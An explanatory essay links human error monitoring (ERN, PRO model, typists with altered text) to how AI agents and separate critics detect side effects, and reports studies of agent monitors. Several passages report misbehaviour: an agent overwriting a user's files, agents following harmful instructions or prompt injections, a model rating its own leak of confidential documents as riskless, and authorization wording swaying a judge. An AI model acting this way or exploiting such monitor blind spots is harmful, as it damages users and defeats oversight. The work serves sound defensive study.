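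The biological part of the theory is also uncertain. LoTemplio and colleagues report that some studies support a link between dopamine and the ERN, while others find no clear link or one that involves only certain dopamine receptors.

### Surprising results, good or bad

Alexander and Brown (2010), in *Computational models of performance monitoring and cognitive control*, proposed the predicted response-outcome (PRO) model, in which the brain predicts particular events and not just how good they will be. (This Alexander isn't the author of the aviation study.) The model keeps a separate prediction for each combination of a response and an outcome, such as "pressed left, correct" or "pressed left, wrong".

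The mathematical version appeared a year later, from Alexander and Brown (2011), in *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor*. The region in the title includes the anterior cingulate cortex. In the model, its activity reflects negative surprise:

negative surprise = Σᵢ max(Vᵢ − rᵢ, 0)

In this formula, Vᵢ is the predicted probability of event i, and rᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Only an expected event that doesn't happen adds to the total. "Negative" refers to this absence, so missing an expected punishment counts the same as missing an expected reward. The model also computes positive surprise, which reverses the subtraction to measure unexpected events.

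Suppose a person expects to be correct with probability 0.9 and wrong with probability 0.1. If they make an error, the expected success does not occur, and negative surprise is 0.9. If they are correct, negative surprise is only 0.1. The next table compares this with a task so hard that people expect to be wrong 70 percent of the time.

| Expected share of errors | Negative surprise after an error | Negative surprise after a correct response |
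|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Alexander and Brown simulated a flanker task with a 70 percent error rate and found that correct responses produced a larger signal than errors, the reverse of the usual pattern. They cite experimental results consistent with this finding. Errors are rare in most experiments, so they are usually both unwanted and unexpected, which makes it hard to tell which of the two the brain is responding to.

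The PRO model offers another explanation of the evidence for response conflict. A flanker row such as SHS makes two responses likely, so more predictions become active even if the brain never measures the conflict between them. In an experiment that Alexander and Brown cite, people sometimes had to make both responses at once, so the responses did not exclude each other. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex was similar to when people had to choose one.

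The model also predicts when each outcome will occur. This matches recordings from single neurons in monkeys, whose activity rises until a reward is due, then stops if the reward comes or peaks and slowly fades if it doesn't. In the simulation, even a correct outcome caused surprise if the feedback came 400 milliseconds late. The researchers fitted the model only to people's response times and error rates, using seven adjustable parameters for ten data points, so it matches the brain recordings in general pattern but not in exact size.

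Alexander and Brown compare the predicting part of their model to a motor forward model that works at the level of goals. Their later paper, *A general role for medial prefrontal cortex in event prediction* (2014), notes evidence that the medial prefrontal cortex also responds to failed predictions about events that don't depend on the person's actions. Such a signal can show that something unexpected happened without showing who caused it.

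### Evidence that separates value from surprise

Both accounts predict a strong signal after a rare error. For an unexpectedly good result, Holroyd and Coles predict a signal with the opposite sign from the one for a bad result, while the PRO model predicts the same sign because both results are surprising.

*Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing* (Hoy, Steiner and Knight, 2021) compared these predictions using the EEG of 32 people. The participants watched lights move around a circle and pressed a button when they judged that one second had passed. Software adjusted how close they had to be, so that they won on about 83 percent of trials in easy blocks and 18 percent in hard ones. The researchers estimated each person's expectation on every trial. Based on the average win rates, with a win worth +1 and a loss worth −1, the expected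 value was 0.66 in easy blocks and −0.64 in hard ones.

| Result | Signed error (actual minus expected) | Size of the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Win in an easy block | +0.34 | 0.34 |
| Loss in an easy block | −1.66 | 1.66 |
| Win in a hard block | +1.64 | 1.64 |
| Loss in a hard block | −0.36 | 0.36 |

When the researchers analysed all the results together, the voltage at the front of the head followed the signed error, most strongly 216 milliseconds after the feedback, which seemed to support Holroyd and Coles. Separating the good results from the bad ones showed that two responses to the size of a surprise had overlapped and looked like a single signed signal. A larger surprise made the voltage at the front more negative after bad results and made the voltage more positive after good results, mostly further back on the head and about 100 milliseconds later.

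Neither account fits these results in its original form. *Randomised prior feedback modulates neural signals of outcome monitoring* describes a revision of the reinforcement-learning account by the researchers who proposed it. In the revised version, any unexpected event that matters to the task causes a dip in voltage, and an unexpected reward also causes a rise. *Relative Changes from Prior Reward Contingencies Can Constrain Brain Correlates* found some support for both accounts. Unexpected good results produced a more negative voltage than expected good ones, as the PRO model predicts. But the difference between rewards and missed rewards was most reliable when people expected something good, which is more consistent with Holroyd and Coles.

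These experiments measured responses to feedback. Researchers initially assumed that the dip after bad feedback and the ERN came from the same error-monitoring system, but LoTemplio and colleagues explain that later evidence pointed to a response to rewards instead. The results are therefore evidence against a simple signed signal for feedback, but they are weaker evidence about the ERN that follows a wrong key press.

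It is useful for an agent to distinguish between noticing that a result was unexpected and judging whether it was bad. A designer can build these as separate steps, whether or not the brain separates them.

### Predicting the result of a tool call

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. A language model can do this in words by describing what it expects to be true after a tool call. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a project meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday. The agent could check for unexpected results in four steps.

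1. **Predict.** Before the call, the agent writes down that the meeting's date will change and that nothing else in the calendar or the outbox will.
2. **Observe.** After the call, it reads the calendar and the outbox. The success message isn't enough, because it may confirm only the new date.
3. **Compare.** It lists the changes it didn't predict and the predicted changes that didn't happen:

   unexpected changes = observed ∖ predicted

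   missing changes = predicted ∖ observed

4. **Attribute.** It works out which of the unexpected changes it caused.

Suppose the agent finds that the date has changed, six emails have gone out to guests, and a colleague has declined a different meeting. It predicted only the date change, so the emails and the colleague's reply are unexpected. The emails left the user's account in the same second as the tool call, while the reply came from the colleague's account, so the agent probably caused only the emails. If the records were less clear, the agent could predict what would have happened had it done nothing, as in the stepwise baseline for impact penalties. It would still have to decide whether the user wanted the guests to hear about the move.

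The list of predicted changes that didn't happen can be just as useful. In the Gemini CLI case, the command to create a folder failed and the agent then overwrote a user's files. The list would have included the missing folder before the agent moved anything.

Written predictions have to be accurate, though. Suppose a world model predicts 20 fields of a record and gets each one right 98 percent of the time, with independent errors. It would get all 20 right only 67 percent of the time, so about a third of normal actions would produce at least one false mismatch. Vaguer predictions would cause fewer false alarms but would also match more of the wrong results.

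Agents should be able to predict the results of writes more precisely than those of reads, which is encouraging because side effects come from writes. An agent that looks up an account balance usually does so because it doesn't know the balance, so it can predict little more than a plausible range. An agent that changes a meeting's date knows what the new date should be and can expect the other fields to stay the same.

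Language models already compute a rough kind of prediction error, because they assign a low likelihood to unexpected text in a tool result. But the earlier experiments with inconsistent tool results showed that unexpected text doesn't always change the model's next action.

A separate world model doesn't necessarily solve this. In tests, agents have tended not to consult world models and have misread the simulated results. Software could address the first problem by requiring a prediction before every write. Misreading is harder to fix, because an agent that misunderstands the prediction will check the real result against the wrong standard. Ordinary code could compare the predicted and observed results instead, which would avoid some of that risk as long as both use the same format.

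### How often agents notice wrong tool results

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often agents notice that a tool has gone wrong during a task. The study used 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel booking service and a trading platform. The six models tested were an ordinary and a reasoning version from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Of the 1,920 runs, 1,694 were usable. In the rest, the agent never made a call that would have triggered the planned fault.

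Software between the agent and its tools introduced one fault per run, except in the fault-free runs. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error message: a timeout, an unavailable tool, and a renamed parameter. In the fourth kind, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value. For example, the software changed a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropped an item from a list. Another language model, which wasn't told whether there had been a fault, then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

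| What the tool returned | Runs | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A normal result, with no fault | 306 | 26.8% |

If the 26.8 percent in the last row counts as the false-alarm rate, d′ is about 2.0 for explicit errors but only 0.8 for plausible wrong values. Taken alone, the 58.8 percent would overstate the agents' ability to detect such values.

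The three explicit faults had almost identical detection rates, between 91.2 and 91.6 percent, even though the agent had to respond differently to each. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message more than to the content of the result. To notice a wrong value, the agent has to compare it with something else, for example by checking whether the reported amount of fuel would fit in the tank. Timing doesn't explain the gap, because timeouts and wrong values typically appeared at the same point in a run.

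The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, on average, than the ordinary models from the same families. They were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action, but recovered from faults about equally often. The drop in detection was clearest for Qwen, at 16.6 points. It depended on the statistical method for Claude and wasn't significant for DeepSeek. Three pairs of models are too few to show that reasoning generally makes agents less likely to notice faults, but the study gives no reason to expect that more reasoning will fix the problem.

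Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check briefly, after each tool call, whether the result was what they expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points in the ordinary model and 2.5 points in the reasoning model, but neither change was significant. Detection of plausible wrong values fell from 60.6 to 59.6 percent. Sun and colleagues had earlier found that a short warning helped models detect silent errors, but their models were asked to judge a single result, while Kraishan's agents had to notice the problem in the middle of a task.

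The agents were instructed to compare each result with an expectation, but they didn't have to write the expectation down before seeing the result. An agent that forms its expectation afterwards can easily base it on the result. The experiment therefore shows that one general reminder failed in one family of models, but it didn't test the four-step procedure above.

The results also call for caution because an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as not noticing, and because the judging model agreed with a human on 86 percent of the cases that both had coded. It is also unclear how much noticing helps. Agents that noticed a fault were somewhat more likely to recover than agents that missed the same kind of fault, but the link weakened when Kraishan accounted for differences between models.

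Most importantly, these were tool faults, not side effects. When the tool returned a wrong value, the environment was in the correct state and only the agent's information about it was false. In the disk-space example, the information was accurate and the harm was in the environment, so an agent could become very good at spotting false tool results and still miss the damage to the billing program.

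Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. If an agent or developer tried to identify side effects in these environments by comparing a run with an earlier clean one, more than a third of the comparisons would show a difference even when nothing had gone wrong with the tools.

### Surprise and harm

Even a perfect comparison between prediction and result would measure how surprising the result was rather than how harmful. In one study of a video world model, a change of colour was enough to raise the prediction error, though such a change may matter to nobody. Similarly, on an office server, a harmless new log file could be more surprising than a missing customer record if the agent had good reason to expect no change in the logs and had never seen the record.

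The reverse case is worse, because an expected side effect raises no error. If the agent knows that moving a meeting sends six emails, it will predict the emails, observe them and find no mismatch. As an agent learns more about its environment, it will predict more of its own side effects, so the comparison will catch fewer of them. The same problem appears in the PRO simulation with frequent errors, where errors are no longer surprising once they are expected.

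A good prediction can still help if the agent compares it with the user's request before acting. Before moving the meeting, the agent could check whether the request calls for emailing the guests. In the PRO model, too, predicted outcomes can lead the brain to cancel a planned action. The agent has to check foreseen side effects against the request because comparing the prediction with the result will show no difference.

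Finally, an agent has nothing to compare with its prediction if it never observes the change, as with the billing failure in the disk-space example. An agent that knew about the billing program could predict that the next run would succeed by a certain time. If the run then failed, an expected event would be absent, which is what the PRO model detects. But something would have to check for that event at the end of the month, after the agent had finished.

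## Checking the action and checking its result

An agent can look for signs of error in the record of what it did or in the files and accounts it changed. People have a similar choice when they type, because they can feel which keys they press and see the text on the screen. These two sources normally match, but in 2010 the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump published experiments in which a computer secretly made the two differ.

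### Typists with altered text

*Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing* (Yong, 2010) describes three experiments. In the first, 22 skilled typists typed 600 words, one at a time, and saw their typing appear below each target word. According to *The fingers don't lie*, in Science News, the computer corrected about 45 percent of the typists' errors and put errors into about 6 percent of the words, so someone who typed "sweat" might see "swaet".

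The typists slowed down after their real errors, including those the computer had corrected, but not after errors the computer had inserted. In questionnaires afterwards, most still took credit for the corrections and blame for the inserted errors. Even when the researchers asked directly about secret corrections, about 20 percent said they had noticed nothing unusual.

In the second experiment, 24 typists reported after each word whether they had typed it correctly. This is more informative than asking at the end of a session, when people might not remember individual words. In the third, the researchers explained the trick beforehand and asked typists to tell their own errors from the computer's.

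| | Real error, corrected by the computer | Correct word, error inserted by the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Typing speed afterwards | Slower | No slowing |
| Reports in the second experiment | Typists took credit for more than 80% | Typists took the blame for about 70% |
| Reports in the third experiment | Typists noticed about half | Typists noticed fairly reliably |

When the computer corrected an error, typists usually reported that they had typed the word correctly, but their fingers slowed as they would after an error.

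### The two-loop account

Logan and Crump explain this with two control loops. The outer loop chooses a word and passes it to the inner loop, which turns it into letters and keystrokes. The outer loop checks the text on the screen against the intended word, and typists report the result of that check. The inner loop checks the keystrokes using sensations from the fingers, largely without the typist's awareness. Changing the text on the screen can therefore make the outer loop's check wrong without affecting the inner loop's.

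Typists' own descriptions fit this account. In a survey reported in *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, they said they used the screen more often than any other source to detect errors. *Performance Break-down Effects Dissociate from Error Detection Effects in Typing* (Kalfaoğlu and Stafford, 2014) cites an experiment by Wilbert and Haider that changed whether typists interpreted an unexpected feeling as an error, without changing the feedback from their fingers. The outer loop may therefore be able to override the inner one.

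However, people can report many errors without seeing the text. In *Using Signal Detection Theory to Investigate the Role of Visual Information* (Pinet and Nozari, 2020), 41 people typed spoken words under time pressure and then said whether they had made an error. In half of the trials, the screen stayed blank until they had answered.

| | Text visible | Screen blank |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported | 69% | 54% |
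| d′ for reports | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Errors that typists tried to correct | 28% | 8% |
| d′ for corrections | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Typists still reported more than half of their errors when the screen was blank, so information from inside the typing process evidently reaches awareness. The screen may dominate mainly when it conflicts with that information, as in Logan and Crump's experiments.

Correction declined much more than awareness did. In a second experiment, showing a dot for each letter raised the share of errors that people tried to correct from 4 to 9 percent, but had no significant effect on how many they reported. Noticing an error takes less information than correcting it, which requires knowing what to repair. The dots help typists delete the right letter by showing how far along the word they are.

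Logan had also argued that typists need conscious control to repair an error. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, tested this using nearly 15,000 typing errors. In their first study, typists reported no error on 173 of the 900 words where they had pressed backspace (19 percent). In the second, where typists had to type "yes" or "no" to rule out a wrong button press, the figure was 394 of 3,817 (10 percent). When asked whether they had tried to correct those 394 words, they said no for 61 percent. Pinet and Nozari argue against forgetting as the cause, because typists should have forgotten repairs in the middle of a word most often, and they did not. But a successfully repaired word looks right on the screen, so some typists may have been judging the final text despite instructions to count corrected errors.

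The loops may not be fully separate either. In *Twisting fingers* (Pinet and Nozari, 2018), 42 people quickly typed four-word sequences from memory. Consonants moved between the last two words 185 times when those words shared a vowel, as in "fog top", and 142 times when they didn't, as in "fog tip". This is probably because typing the shared letter also activates the other word, which would mean that information flows from letters back to words. The study is about how people produce text, so it is only indirect evidence about how they monitor it.

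Whatever caused an error can also slow typing, so slowing is not a clear sign that the typist detected the error. Kalfaoğlu and Stafford had 19 people type 100 sentences without visual feedback and found that their speed became more variable before errors. They attribute this variability to a breakdown in fluent typing, and the slowing during and after errors to detection. Overall, the later studies support the distinction between checking keystrokes and checking text, but not the idea that the two checks operate independently.

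### What corresponds to the fingers and the screen

For an agent, the nearest equivalent of checking keystrokes is rereading its tool calls in the trajectory. This would catch a slip such as deleting folder 11 after deciding to delete folder 17. The trajectory keeps the exact command, which gives the agent an advantage over a typist, whose feeling of a keystroke fades. The equivalent of looking at the screen is inspecting the environment state, for example by opening the folder or reading the calendar.

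A tool's success message usually means only that the tool ran the command without an error. It differs from both kinds of feedback a typist gets, which are the sensations of the movement itself and the text it produces on the screen. In the disk-space example, the agent would have received the same message for deleting a useless cache. An agent that treats the message as if it showed the result has checked much less than it seems to have.

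The typist also has an easier comparison to make, because the target word and the typed word are both on the screen and nothing else is needed to judge the response. An agent sees only the parts of the environment that it queries, so it has to know what to look for. Its observations also arrive as tool results in the same trajectory as its actions, so its two sources of evidence are less independent than the typist's fingers and eyes.

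### Giving a judge one source or both

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tested how much each source contributes. They had language models judge other agents' work and varied only what the judge could read, keeping the underlying model and definition of harm the same. The trajectory judge received the task, the tool calls and the agent's final message. The state judge could inspect the environment with read-only tools but didn't receive the trajectory. A combined judge had both the trajectory and the tools.

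The episodes came from three environments. Two of them, a Linux file system and a web browser, belong to DecodingTrust-Arena, a collection of tasks designed to provoke harmful behavior. The third, OS-Harm, consists of 150 recorded episodes of an agent operating a computer, which people had labelled as harmful or harmless. In OS-Harm, the state judge read recorded screens and original files instead of a live machine, and the trajectory judge also received a description of the final screen, so the two sources were less cleanly separated.

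The table shows which of the two single-source judges caught each harm that actually occurred.

| Environment | Both | State judge only | Trajectory judge only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 44 |
| Browser | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| OS-Harm | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 61 |
| All | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 | 127 |

The trajectory judge caught 60 percent of the harms, the state judge caught 78 percent, and the two together caught 86 percent. The trajectory judge did worst in the browser, probably because a click, unlike a typed command, doesn't indicate its effect. In one browser task, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The trajectory recorded an ordinary write, and only the browser's stored data showed that the user's card was gone.

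Eight of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge caught were OS-Harm episodes in which the agent went along with a harmful instruction but didn't change the environment. Inspecting the environment can't reveal such attempts. This limitation matters less for side effects, which are changes by definition.

When one judge was given everything, including an account of what happened, it looked at the environment much less than the state judge did. On the 150 OS-Harm episodes, this combined judge averaged 12.6 tool calls, compared with 24.1 for the state judge. Counting only the calls that gathered evidence, the averages were 7.4 and 18.5. In one browser episode, the combined judge missed a harm that the state judge found.

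The combined judge investigated less, but it wasn't clearly less accurate. Setia and colleagues' counts for the three environments add up to 102 of 126 harms caught by the combined judge and 99 of 127 by the state judge, although they write that the combined judge missed more. The finding that two separate verdicts caught more harms than a single combined verdict did is better supported, and most of that advantage came from OS-Harm.

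The extra coverage also brought more false alarms. On OS-Harm's 86 harmless episodes, the trajectory judge raised 6 false alarms, while the state judge and the combined judge raised 14 each. Counting an episode as flagged if either single-source judge flagged it produced 15. That rule has a d′ of about 1.7, compared with 1.9 for the trajectory judge alone, so adding the state judge there had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for an alarm. The browser results are stronger evidence for inspecting the state, because the state judge caught 21 of 22 harms without a false alarm, though it gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless episodes. The file-system tasks included only one harmless episode, too few to measure false alarms.

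A state check on OS-Harm took 148 seconds and cost 3.6 cents on average with a DeepSeek model, and cost 51 cents with GPT-4.1. The combined judge was cheaper with both models, at 2.1 and 27 cents. Setia and colleagues don't recommend the state judge for continuous monitoring because it is expensive and its verdicts vary between runs. They suggest running it once over a set of test tasks, then turning its findings into cheap automatic checks.

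Another experiment tested whether the wording of a task can sway a judge that reads the trajectory. Two harmful file-copying tasks had five wordings each, and an agent ran each version three times, always with the same harmful command. The trajectory judge caught 4 of 6 harms when the task asked for a short confirmation of compliance, and 1 of 6 when the same request followed an opening statement that the work was authorized. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24), so the experiment doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much wording matters. The state judge caught all 30 harms, which is a reason to keep its verdict separate from the trajectory judge's.

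The study is limited as evidence about whether an agent can notice its own side effects. Its judges assessed each episode after it had ended, too late to prevent any harm. Also, one harm, a program that records keystrokes, hadn't yet taken effect when the state judge checked.

Many of the harms were also provoked deliberately. One task instructed the agent to copy a user's access log into a folder called "stolen_user_data". In OS-Harm, 41 of the 61 harmful episodes involved deliberate misuse by the user, and another 12 involved prompt injection, text planted in a document or web page to divert the agent. The other eight are closer to unwanted side effects, because the agent caused harm while working on an ordinary request. Two file-system tasks are also closer to this kind, because an innocent-sounding instruction had a harmful side effect. The trajectory judge and the state judge each caught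 four of these ten cases. Ten cases are too few to rank the judges, but they don't suggest that the state judge's overall advantage extends to accidents.

### Comparing the state before and after

In the disk-space example, the checks available to the agent differ a great deal in what they could reveal.

| Check | What the agent would find | Kind of error this could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the tool call | The command names the intended folder | Deleting the wrong folder by a slip |
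| Read the success message | The command ran | A command that failed |
| Measure the free space | 40 more gigabytes | A deletion that didn't free the space |
| List the folders afterwards | The remaining folders | An unexpected folder that is still there |
| Compare with a file list made beforehand | The names of all the deleted files | Loss of files the agent didn't know about |
| Search the scheduled jobs for the folder's name | A monthly billing job that reads it | The coming billing failure |

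The first four checks would all look normal. The fifth requires a snapshot, which is a record of the state before the action. With one, software can calculate

added = after ∖ before

removed = before ∖ after

and can compare the contents of anything that appears in both. Without the snapshot, an added file is still there to find, but a removed file leaves nothing behind. One of the file-system harms in Setia and colleagues' study was a deletion of this kind. The state judge missed it because it couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. The combined judge caught it, having access to a trajectory that contained the delete command.

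The agent in the disk-space example also has its delete command in the trajectory, along with the earlier list of large folders, so it knows that a folder is gone. But it doesn't know which files were inside, because it never listed them. A name such as "billing-input" would have been a strong hint, but it was deleted along with the file. Evidence about whether a deletion is safe is often in the thing being deleted, so the agent has to collect it before deleting.

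A snapshot can be a full copy of the files or just a list of them. A list of 100,000 files, with about 100 bytes for each name, size and date, takes up 10 megabytes. It would show which files were missing but couldn't restore them. A full copy could, but a 40-gigabyte copy on the same disk would use up the space that the user asked for.

Even a perfect comparison of files wouldn't directly identify the billing failure. It would show that one folder was removed, as the agent intended, and that the billing program's own files were unchanged. To expose the side effect, the snapshot would also have to cover what programs can do. For example, if the billing program has a test mode, the agent could run it before and after moving the folder somewhere temporary. A pass followed by a failure would reveal the problem a month early, before any data was lost.

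The scope of the comparison therefore matters as much as its accuracy. Setia and colleagues make a related point about OS-Sentinel, a system for phone agents that compares device state without a separate rule for each task. It can catch a stolen file under any name, but only if the file is somewhere it monitors. An agent's side effects may fall outside that area, and no snapshot of a connected system covers everything.

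### Attributing changes in a shared environment

A before-and-after comparison shows that something changed, but not who or what changed it. While the agent works on the office server, a colleague might save a spreadsheet and a cleanup program might delete temporary files. The comparison would list those changes next to the agent's own.

Typists took the blame for errors that the computer had inserted and credit for corrections it had made. An agent that relied on the final state could similarly take responsibility for a colleague's deletion, or overlook its own because an automatic backup had already restored the file.

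One of the harms in Setia and colleagues' study may involve the same confusion. The environment contained suspicious entries in a file that controls which machines certain web addresses lead to. The separate check that the researchers used to decide which harms were real counted these entries as harm by the agent, as did the trajectory judge. But all the judges that could inspect the state reported that the entries were there before the agent started, and the evidence recorded by the researchers' check supports this. The researchers concluded that the label looked wrong. It was one of the ten labelled harms that only the trajectory judge had reported.

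A snapshot from just before the action would settle a case like this, because the action can't have caused anything already in it. Changes that happen during the task are harder to attribute. The simplest method is to match them against the agent's tool calls, but this misses indirect effects, such as the emails that calendar software sends when an agent moves a meeting.

System logs can help by recording which account made each change and when. They help less if the agent works through the user's account, because the log lists both their changes under the same name. Giving the agent its own account fixes that, but if the agent's change triggers another program, that program will still log its actions under a different account. The agent would have to trace the email back to the calendar software, and from there to its own command.

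Taking snapshots closer together captures fewer unrelated changes. If other people and programs make an average of six changes an hour, a ten-minute task will overlap with one change on average, while a five-second window around a single tool call will overlap with one about once in every 120 calls. But a short window also misses delayed effects, such as the billing failure that comes weeks later.

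The most direct test is to run two copies of the environment, one with the action and one without, and compare them. The stepwise baseline for impact penalties makes the same comparison in theory. In practice, the copies can come to differ for reasons unrelated to the action, and nobody can copy the colleagues and outside companies involved in real office work.

Some harms also have more than one cause. Suppose the folder really was unused when the agent inspected it, but a colleague moved the billing files into it a minute before the agent deleted it. Neither action alone would have caused the failure. The agent would catch most such cases if it checked the folder again immediately before deleting it. If it only compared snapshots afterwards, it would have to work out what the colleague had done.

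Mistaken attribution can cause side effects. If an agent finds a folder of old contracts missing and assumes it deleted the folder, it might restore the folder from a backup. If a colleague had deleted the folder because the law required it, the agent would have undone a change it had no permission to undo.

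## A separate critic

In most of the checks so far, the agent judges its own actions. A critic is a separate model, or a separate call to the same model, that judges them instead. Its human counterpart is a second person, like the air traffic controllers who caught most of the errors in the aviation reports.

### How critics work

A critic receives at least the user's request and the agent's latest action, and usually the whole trajectory so far. Some critics can also inspect the environment state.

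A critic's simplest output is a verdict, such as "allow" or "block". The critic can also score each step, which lets a developer set the threshold for an alarm, or it can write an objection. In the disk-space example, a useful objection would be that the agent never checked which programs use the folder. The critic could write this without knowing about the billing program, because it only has to notice the missing check.

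Models diagnose some errors much better than others. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) gave models records of tool use that contained errors and scored how well they diagnosed each one. When the error was recent, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash both scored lowest on redundant tool calls, at 32 and 69 out of 100. Their best scores, 58 and 84, were for missing or wrong parameters. A redundant call is the closest of these errors to a side effect, because the agent did something the task didn't need.

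A critic that runs before an action can block it but has to predict its effects. One that runs after the action can use the result. One that runs at the end can review the whole trajectory but can't prevent anything. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of agents, therefore defines the best window for intervening in each case and scores monitors on their timing.

Many critics are ordinary language models with instructions about what to look for, but developers can also train a model specifically as a critic. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to judge complete solutions. Process reward models, which came later, score each step of a model's reasoning. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three weaknesses of these models, which are errors in the training labels, biased rewards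 and poor transfer to new tasks.

To train a critic on individual steps, developers need example trajectories in which each step has a label, y, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The critic gives a probability of error, p, and training reduces

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If a step is wrong and the critic gives a probability of 0.1 that it is wrong, the loss is 2.30. At 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

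### Shared blind spots

Suppose an agent errs on 10 percent of its actions and a critic misses 20 percent of errors. In 1,000 actions, the agent makes 100 errors. If the critic's failures are independent of the agent's, it misses 20 of those errors, so 2 percent of all actions are undetected errors.

Now suppose half of the agent's errors come from blind spots that the critic shares, such as a false belief about what a command does. The critic misses all 50 of those and 20 percent of the other 50, which makes 60. In general,

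share of actions with an unnoticed error = e × [s + (1 − s) × m]

where e is the agent's error rate, s is the share of its errors that fall in shared blind spots, and m is the critic's miss rate for the rest. Even a critic that caught every other error would still miss 50. Adding a second critic, also with a 20 percent miss rate, would reduce the unnoticed errors from 20 to 4 if all failures were independent, but only from 60 to 52 if both critics had the agent's blind spots.

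Real models do make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong. Models agreed more when they shared a developer or architecture, and when they were more accurate, so shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. Song (2026) reports in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

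The rate was 87 percent in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Some of this agreement may be due to the questions, since one wrong option can mislead almost any model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this, which matters for choosing a critic because a different model wouldn't help much with an error that almost any model would make.

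For numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. The standard formula for the number of independent estimates that N correlated ones are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With N = 30 and r = 0.59, the result is about 1.65, so 30 such estimates are worth fewer than two independent ones.

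These figures come from models answering questions, whereas a critic judges an answer or action. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models as citation checkers and found that those with similar false-alarm rates also tended to make the same errors, so adding another checker of the same kind provided little independent evidence.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a checker improves another model's answers:

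verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a model answers 70 percent of questions correctly and a checker accepts 95 percent of its correct answers. If the checker also accepts 40 percent of the wrong ones, accuracy among the accepted answers is about 15 percentage points higher than the model's original accuracy. If it accepts 80 percent of the wrong ones, the gain is less than 4 points.

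On questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, checking usually helped most when the checker came from a different family of models and least when a model checked itself. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models gain little from checking themselves because they already do so while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of the answers from Qwen3, one such family.

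A different model is not always a better critic, though. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its difference from Claude. A smaller model from a third company did no better than Claude. Because the errors were planted, the experiment couldn't measure how often a critic shares the blind spots that led to an author's own errors.

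### The same model in a fresh context

A separate call to the same model can avoid one source of bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote fixes for software bugs and rated whether the fixes were correct. When a fix was presented for review in a new conversation, the ratings separated working fixes from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated a fix it had written earlier in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in a single response.

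With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and the usual assumption of normal distributions, an AUROC of 0.99 means catching 95 percent of failing fixes, while 0.89 means catching only 54 percent. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 after leaking the documents itself.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came from the code appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and it was much weaker for code that another model had written. That weaker bias could explain why Song found no significant advantage for a fresh session over the original one, since the planted errors weren't the reviewing model's own.

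A developer who tests a critic on a fixed set of other models' errors may overestimate how well it will judge its own errors. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action to a new context. This removes the bias that comes from the conversation, but the critic still has the same training and therefore many of the same blind spots.

### People and models watching household tasks

A critic also has to flag errors at the right time. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models as monitors of simulated household tasks such as making coffee. Software generated correct sequences of actions, then added errors, such as using a fork to add sugar. It chose error types to match the rates reported in people with strokes, brain injuries or dementia. The monitors read one action at a time and judged whether an error had just occurred.

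The table covers 30 correct episodes and 26 episodes with an error that became visible before the end. An alarm counts as timely only at the exact step where the error first becomes visible.

| Monitor | Timely alarm | Too early | Too late | No alarm | False alarms in correct episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 15% | 0% | 12% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 8% | 12% | 31% | 30% |
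| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42% | 19% | 12% | 27% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 23% | 27% | 8% | 77% |
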